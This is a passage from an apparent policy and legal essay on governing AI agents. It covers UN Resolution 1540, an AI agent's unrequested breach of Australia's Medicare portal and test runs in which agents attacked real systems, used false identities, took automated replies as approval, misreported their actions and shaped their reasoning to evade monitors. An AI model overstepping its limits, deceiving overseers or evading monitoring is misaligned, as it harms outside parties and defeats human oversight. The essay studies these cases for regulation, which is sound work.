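| 2 | Adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring or using them, and from attempting, assisting or financing this | Yes |
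| 3(a) | Account for and secure the weapons and related materials in production, use, storage and transport | No |
| 3(b) | Protect them physically | No |
| 3(c) | Police borders and stop illicit trafficking and brokering | Yes |
| 3(d) | Control exports, transit and end users, with penalties | Partly |
| 4 | Report to a new committee of the Council | No |

The remaining paragraphs preserve the existing treaties, encourage national control lists, invite states to help one another and call for cooperation. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes reporting as an obligation, although the resolution only "calls upon" states to submit a first report.

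Paragraph 2 requires states to criminalise. It does not mention intent, and its phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" gives an example without limiting the rule, so a state could in principle comply by creating an offence that requires no guilty mind. But the law must still prohibit an act by someone, and the paragraph's references to attempts, accomplices and financiers fit people who are carrying out a plan.

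The duty in paragraph 3(a) to account for materials applies regardless of who uses them. If a laboratory keeps an accurate inventory of a nerve agent's ingredients, it can detect a missing bottle whether a thief took it or an AI agent used it in an overnight experiment. The company that found half a kilogram of toxin on a Monday morning might have found it on Saturday if its government had required a running count of what the machines consumed and produced. But "related materials" covers only items that appear in the treaties or on national control lists, so an inventory of those items would miss a poison that an AI agent made entirely from unlisted chemicals.

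### Whether an AI agent is an "entity"

Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An AI agent is not an individual, but it might be an entity in the loose sense that covers anything that exists. The definition does not mention legal personality or a human mind, so someone could start from this wording to argue that the resolution covers an agent that made a pathogen without being asked.

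Treating the agent itself as an "entity" fits poorly with the rest of the text and with the Council's sanctions lists, where entities are organisations such as companies and armed groups. Paragraph 2 requires laws that prohibit non-State actors from making weapons, and nobody can prosecute or fine a program that owns nothing. It is easier to read the company operating the agent as the entity and the agent as part of its equipment. Paragraph 2 then applies to the company, subject to whatever mental element national law adds.

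AI can also fall under the other two definitions. "Means of delivery" includes unmanned systems that can deliver these weapons, but only if they are "specially designed" to do so. An autonomous drone built to spray a nerve agent qualifies, but a general-purpose model does not. "Related materials" includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce the weapons. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not account for intangible, dual-use AI technologies. That is broadly right in practice, but the definition does not exclude intangible technology. If a state added the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen to its control list, paragraph 3(a) would arguably require the state to account for and secure them. The United States removed the only entry for model weights from its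 control list in November 2026.

### What implementation has achieved

The Council created the 1540 Committee for no more than two years, but has kept extending it, most recently until November 2032. By the committee's 2022 review, about 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report. Many states have passed laws they previously lacked. When a state asks for help, the committee matches it with others that can provide it.

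The 1540 Committee can more easily check whether a state has passed a law than whether dangerous materials are locked up. It has a small group of experts, works mainly from what governments submit or publish, and cannot inspect a laboratory without an invitation. The resolution requires states to take "appropriate effective" measures but does not define them. Poorer states may lack the inspectors and customs officers to enforce the laws they have adopted. Controls on biological materials have tended to lag behind those on nuclear and chemical ones.

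The resolution has also had a legitimacy problem from the beginning, because the fifteen governments on the Security Council made law for all the others. Reaching Critical Will recounts that an American draft circulated for months among the five permanent members before the ten elected members or the public could join the debate.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Resolution 1540 does not cover this because no weapon was involved, but the duty of due diligence might.

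OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Services Australia's portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had needed no account or password, because the server ran commands submitted through the public query page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

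The Medicare portal incident is much closer to the retailer's price collection than the Hugging Face attack was. Nobody had told the agent to attack anything. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an ordinary customer's agent might have stopped.

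TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. The company waited another 30 days, until 10 September, before e-mailing an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

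The Australian government was also slow to pass the warning on internally. Staff saw the e-mail the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the official investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach themselves.

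At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that the agent's dealings with three other sites appeared "entirely normal".

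Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A taskforce has been examining whether anyone broke Australian law, but it would have difficulty finding a person who intended the access.

### What the United States would have had to know and do

Australia could not plausibly attribute the break-in to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company that was running its own test, and nothing suggests that an official directed it. Any claim against the United States would therefore have to rest on due diligence.

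A claim that the United States should have prevented the June breach is weak. The government would have needed to know, or have reason to know, that OpenAI was running agents with weakened safeguards and internet access, and that these agents might attack foreign computers. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs by late May, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's knowledge. The disclosures about Hugging Face did not come until July.

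By August, however, the American government and the public knew that AI agents had broken into outside organisations. The government also had ample capacity to act, with OpenAI headquartered in San Francisco and a large regulatory and intelligence apparatus. It could reasonably have required developers to search their records for other intrusions and report any that affected foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to Washington on 12 August, an American official could have phoned Canberra the same day, four weeks before the e-mail.

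The United States would reply that it did not know about this breach, and that *Corfu Channel* requires knowledge. Australia could answer that a government with no reporting rule has chosen not to find out. The vigilance required under *Pulp Mills* supports Australia, as does the phrase "should normally have learned" in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. But both cases concerned other subjects, and many governments deny having any general duty to monitor private computer networks. A month may also be too soon to expect a new federal rule.

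The small scale of the harm also weakens Australia's case. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". That would probably not be significant harm under the Commission's articles, even if a court accepted that copying files has physical consequences. A claim based on sovereignty would not require as much damage, but it is disputed whether remote intrusions violate sovereignty at all.

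The next case would be stronger, because OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the United States can no longer say it had no reason to expect another. If an agent shut down a foreign hospital and the United States still had no way of learning about such incidents, the first four elements of due diligence would be fairly easy to argue. The fifth would depend on how soon anyone in the US government heard about it.

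### The US and China incident channel

Governments can also agree to notify one another without settling what the law requires. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

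Neither government explained how the channel would work. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

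The threshold will decide whether the channel covers harm that nobody intended. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. A breach like the Medicare one would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, and the Medicare breach would fall well short of that. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported before the summit that the talks concerned incidents at the level of national security, which is closer to the threshold Chan expects.

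Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government cannot use a hotline to pass on a warning it has never received. In the Medicare case, the delay was in OpenAI telling anyone outside the company, so a hotline would have shortened it only if OpenAI had told the US government. Even then, the hotline would not have helped Australia, which is not one of the two countries it connects.

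Earlier attempts give some reason for caution. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recalls that this channel did not survive the change of American administration. The new channel has at least survived a dispute over chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough there, but China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,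 Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. That agreement would not apply to an agent that breaks into a statistics portal, because it covers only the deliberate use of AI by armies.

### A 1540-style resolution on AI

Most published proposals for international rules on AI do not call for a binding Security Council resolution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which each party would prohibit and prevent premature development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Like Resolution 1540, it would make governments responsible for private laboratories, but it would bind only the states that joined.

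UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that states should work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the Council in September for measures including common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In these reports, neither man asks for a Chapter VII resolution.

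A Security Council resolution could be adopted quickly and could bind every country at once, so a developer could not escape it by moving its data centres to a state that had stayed out of a treaty. The most useful model would be paragraph 3(a) of Resolution 1540. The Council could require each government to know which companies on its territory run powerful AI agents, to make those companies monitor and contain the agents, and to pass on warnings to other states. None of these duties depends on there being a wrongdoer. They would also specify what due diligence requires, so Australia could point to a written obligation instead of arguing from cases about smelters and mines.

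Drafters might not have to agree on what the agents are. Datan (2005) observes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the 2004 resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist". But it could omit one partly because the weapons it covered were well known, and existing treaties and lists identified the materials. AI has no comparable list, and the same model can summarise a health budget or break into a website.

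*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to the direct participation of private companies, and sometimes strongly opposed to it. This is a serious problem for a body that wants to test models, because it could hardly do so without the developers. It matters less for a resolution like 1540, which leaves each government to regulate its own companies. The problem would arise later, when a UN committee tried to judge from government reports whether a developer's monitoring software was switched on.

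Politics is currently the decisive obstacle. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, and the United States has rejected the idea in advance. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Trump rejecting any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in September that it should share best practices and not establish "a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more open to stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but that is far from accepting binding duties from the Council.

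Even governments that want the Council to discuss AI differ over what it should do. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* suggests that Slovenia's idea of regular briefings on how AI affects peace and security might be a practical way forward. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement by four countries that leaves room for the Council to recognise AI issues in future without claiming to govern them. Briefings would impose no duties, but they could affect what governments have reason to know. A state whose ambassador had attended a briefing on the Medicare breach would find it harder to plead ignorance if one of its own companies' agents did the same thing.

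## Intent, capability and behaviour as triggers for control

A government that knows AI agents can break into computers must still decide which agents to control and when to step in. Every control has a trigger, a fact that someone must establish before the control applies. In computer-crime law, the trigger is usually a person's intent or knowledge. On an export control list, it is what an item can do. Under some newer rules, it is what an AI system does without being asked.

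| | Intent | Capability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must show | A person means harm or knows of it | The system can do something dangerous | The system does it without a request |
| Usual evidence | Orders, messages, purchases | Training compute, benchmarks, expert assessments | Test runs, monitoring logs, incident reports |
| When it applies | Once a person reveals a plan | Often before release | After someone has run the system, sometimes after harm |
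| Typical false alarm | A security researcher who sounds like a criminal | A harmless customer of a powerful model | A model that attacks only because it has spotted a simulation |
| Typical miss | The retailer whose agent steals prices | The clinic whose agent deletes appointments | A model that behaves well only while someone is testing it |

The American export rule on remote access to advanced chips combines two triggers, the exporter's knowledge and the amount of computing power a data centre provides to restricted customers.

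Developers already apply an intent trigger to their customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how the company prepared to release its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter setting in which Astra refuses a broader range of hacking help for accounts that seem to be higher risk. OpenAI has to infer motives from conduct, and a tester hired by a bank to attack its systems may ask much the same questions as a thief. Still, the trigger suits a directed attack, because a criminal who wants a hospital's records encrypted has to ask for it at some point. It is less suited to harm that no human intends, because a retailer that asks only for prices gives no sign of harmful intent.

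A capability trigger could restrict the retailer's agent before the retailer buys it, if its underlying model is good enough at hacking. It would probably miss the clinic's agent, since deleting a database takes no special skill. A behaviour trigger could catch both, but only if someone had tested the agents with a blocked website and with a live database that looked like an old copy.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

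Lawmakers often estimate capability from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

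The EU's AI Act would presume that this model poses "systemic risk", because its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, would not cover it, because that law's threshold is 10^26 operations, roughly four times the model's training compute. The Californian count includes any later fine-tuning.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and a model cannot change the figure by behaving well in a test. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents can solve harder tasks if testers let them use more computing power during the test, and a limit on training compute does not cover that extra power. Training compute is an even poorer guide to whether a model will carry out an attack nobody requested,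 since two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ widely in how often they exceed their instructions.

### The developers' own frameworks

The leading developers' frameworks set capability thresholds directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

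The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for automating AI research. It also has a more exploratory part on models that reason well enough to undermine human control if nobody monitors them. This part comes closer to covering system-initiated harm, but it still concerns what a model could do.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it no longer includes the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. All three frameworks share a weakness, because the companies write the thresholds, judge whether their own models have crossed them, and can change what happens when they do.

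### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to a user's motives or to how often the model attacks without being asked.

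On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter controls, then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of developing attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this one than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it compromised a well-defended browser and operating system.

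OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September and released the model two days later, limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The capability trigger had taken effect on suspicion, more than three weeks before the company was sure and before any customer had used the model.

OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Isolating the model and monitoring everything it does can help with both. Training it to refuse criminal requests helps mainly with malicious users, because a model that breaks into a computer on its own initiative has no such request to refuse.

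Outside tests support the designation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 per cent on a set of long hacking scenarios, against 27 per cent for Sol. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes as caveats that the developer's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

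### Tests of help to a human wrongdoer

Many capability tests measure how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns meaningful help to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat.

Hong and colleagues reported the most direct test of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of building a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) in the internet-only group.

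With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The models are also well over a year old. But even a much larger trial with current models would not show what an AI agent might do with a robotic laboratory. The novices may have failed because of unsteady hands or contaminated samples, and a robot might avoid both problems. The trial also would not show whether an agent would make something dangerous that nobody had asked for.

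AISI's network test measured what the models could do alone, but not how much they would help a human attacker. A regulator who wanted to cover attacks that a human directs as well as attacks that nobody requested would need both kinds of test.

### AISI's simulated attacks

Testers can measure behaviour by giving an agent a permitted task and watching for harmful steps the task does not require. AISI did this with Astra before its release, after agents had attacked real software projects during other tests. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Other language models simulated all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

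According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The filters that normally block hacking were turned off for these runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives an earlier and lower count from AISI of 60 in 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Rewording one instruction cut the rate by a factor of about 30, so a retailer could probably reduce its own risk considerably, but could not eliminate it, by telling an agent which systems are out of bounds.

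Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. An operator who counted only requests for permission would have judged Astra the most careful of the three models.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models differently. The company gave them the hardest tasks from the exercise that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol tried to reach the target in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. A regulator relying on OpenAI's test would have restricted Sol and cleared Astra, while one relying on AISI's might have done the reverse.

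One possible reason is that OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it already knew about, and had since trained Astra to respect security restrictions. AISI warns that testers must also find failures that earlier models never showed. Another possible reason is that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as inclination. A weaker model might attempt as many and fail more often. A behaviour trigger that counts only successes therefore depends partly on capability.

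### Nineteen actions on the live internet

AISI also unintentionally recorded such behaviour on the real internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

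| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to push for its approval. A human reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, up to three days after the behaviour began. It then ended all the runs within about an hour.

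According to OpenAI, AISI counted Sol's two actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the exercise. This is a workable definition for a behaviour trigger because an investigator can apply it using the logs, without deciding what the agent intended or understood.

The set-up encouraged the behaviour to some extent. An error in some instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the disabled filters. But some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with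 real people.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of concerns about the model's behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on without checking back, and in some it gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

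Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. AISI also names persistence as a cause of its July incident. The retailer faces the same trade-off, since an agent that stops at the first blocked website is safe but of little use for collecting prices.

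The decision shows that a developer can act on behaviour alone, even if no customer has been harmed. However, Jain's published remarks give no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether a competitor's model would have passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The blogger thezvi quotes passages from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to those passages, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Thezvi argues that matching the old scores means losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading with each generation.

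### From a rate per run to a number of events

If each run has a probability p of a harmful act, n runs produce n × p such acts on average. If the runs are also independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's break-ins.

OpenAI has published figures that can be used in this calculation. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. Software then flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 flags (0.063 per cent of the tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent).

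| Number of tasks | Astra: expected flags | Astra: chance of at least one | Sol: expected flags | Sol: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 47% | 1.3 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 99.8% | 13.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 627 | Practically certain | 1,346 | Practically certain |

A small firm that gives Astra 1,000 tasks a year might see no problems, while a large one that gives it a million should expect almost two a day. Astra's rate is less than half of Sol's, but the total number of flags would still rise if customers gave Astra more than 2.15 times as many tasks. Every new model could therefore meet a regulator's limit on the rate per run while the amount of harm increased.

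These estimates would be uncertain even if the simulation were perfect. With only 34 flags, sampling error alone means Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 430 to 880 per million tasks. Real incidents may also not be independent. In AISI's July runs, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If incidents are linked in this way, the estimated average could still be right, but the incidents would come in clusters, which are harder for victims to cope with than the same number spread over a year.

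It is also expensive to show that a dangerous act is very rare. If testers see no such act in n independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model attacks outsiders less than once in a million runs would therefore take about three million runs without an attack. In AISI's simulated company network, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

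### Why test rates may not carry over to ordinary use

Testing conditions probably inflate the rates. Testers choose hard tasks, switch off safeguards and often ask the agent to attack something, which ordinary customers mostly don't do. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for possible internet access, and found no cases as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. AISI's figures do not mean that a fifth of Mythos 5's ordinary tasks end in an attack.

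Other features may make the rates too low. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a worry that Transformer, an AI newsletter, raised about Astra on its release. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

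Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the same awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Awareness can also raise the rate, since a model may attack a target only because it correctly judges that the target is fake. AISI considers this possible in Astra's case. But a model that attacks whatever it believes to be fake is safe only if it is always right, and Mythos 5 published its malicious package while mistakenly believing it was in a simulation.

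Some behaviour does not appear in short tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model only after a 24-hour review, once staff were using it under monitoring. The institute wants developers to rely less on a single test before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

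Live monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it usually detects an act only after it has begun. Mint reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be working offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Nothing serious seems to have happened, but a capable agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

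Monitoring may also be getting harder. Much of it depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI tested how well models could control that text when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. OpenAI has not found that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, and in most of these tests it instructed the model to evade its monitors. Even so, a behaviour trigger becomes less reliable if the model can shape the evidence that monitors use.

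### Laws that name what a system does

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents challenge rules based on the assumption that an AI system affects the world only through its human users. A few legal texts already refer to the conduct of the system itself.

| Text | Conduct or tendency of the system | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Could evade human control by deception | Report training and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
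| California's SB 53 | Cyberattacks, certain crimes "if" a human had done them, evading control | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California's wording | Similar, but report within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Loss of control, and tendencies such as "lawlessness" | Assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents | Voluntary |

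President Biden's 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Two of its three examples, helping non-experts to make weapons and enabling powerful cyber-attacks, mainly concerned what people might do with the model. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

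That example departed from the older meaning of dual use, since a model can evade control without anyone misusing it. But it was still a capability trigger, so a model that could deceive its overseers would have met the definition even if it had never done so. A model that often exceeded its instructions, but did so clumsily and openly, might not have met it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

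SB 53 comes closer to a behaviour trigger. It requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

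The comparison with a human offender is difficult to apply to theft, which requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. The statute does not explain whether a court should look for something like that intention in the model or consider only its outward acts. The law lists cyberattacks separately and without the comparison, so the question does not arise for them. An AI agent that crashed a hospital's computers while looking for a password could therefore meet this part of the definition even if no human or machine had a guilty mind.

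The harm thresholds exclude almost everything that has happened so far. California's reporting duty is also narrow, covering incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach almost certainly would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might, because some agents falsified records in a test of hacking, not deception, but the state would still have to show the greater risk.

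New York's legislators first passed a broader rule in June 2025. It would have required a report when a model acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered many unrequested attacks before anyone was hurt. The amended Act largely replaces this rule with California's definitions, so New York will get faster reports of a narrower set of events.

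The EU Code helps developers of the most powerful models comply with the AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks they must always assess, and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also directs them to consider a model's propensities separately from its capabilities. One propensity is "lawlessness", meaning the model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have. This describes the retailer's agent well, and it can apply even when no one dies.

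Developers who follow the Code must send the EU's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal breach. If a similar breach at a European ministry counted as serious, the Code would have required a report 25 days sooner.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. They also doubt that the Act's approach suits agents, because it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. A behaviour trigger avoids that assumption only if someone keeps testing the system and monitoring it in use.

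### The burden on harmless users, and the role of intent

Capability triggers restrict everyone who uses a powerful model, the great majority of whom would do no harm with it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A hospital may be less safe if its security team loses access to the best tool for finding flaws. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders, but it must then decide whom to trust, which again requires judging intent.

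Behaviour triggers can burden harmless users too. Suppose a million tasks include 627 serious violations, as OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of the other tasks would make about 564 correct stops and 5,000 mistaken ones, or nearly nine mistaken stops for every correct one. These error rates are invented, but the imbalance is typical of searches for rare events. It is tolerable if users only have to click a button to continue, but much less so if they lose a night's work.

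Serious crimes generally require a guilty mind, so neither capability nor behaviour is a sound basis for punishing a person. Licensing rules, mandatory tests and orders to withdraw a model can apply without a guilty mind, because they are meant to prevent harm.

Intent also affects what a control should do once it applies. If a criminal ordered an attack, suspending his account may be enough, because the model will still work properly for other customers. If the model attacked without being told to, suspending one customer would leave the cause in place, and the developer may have to withdraw or retrain the model for everyone. Investigators would therefore need to preserve the operator's instructions as well as the agent's logs.
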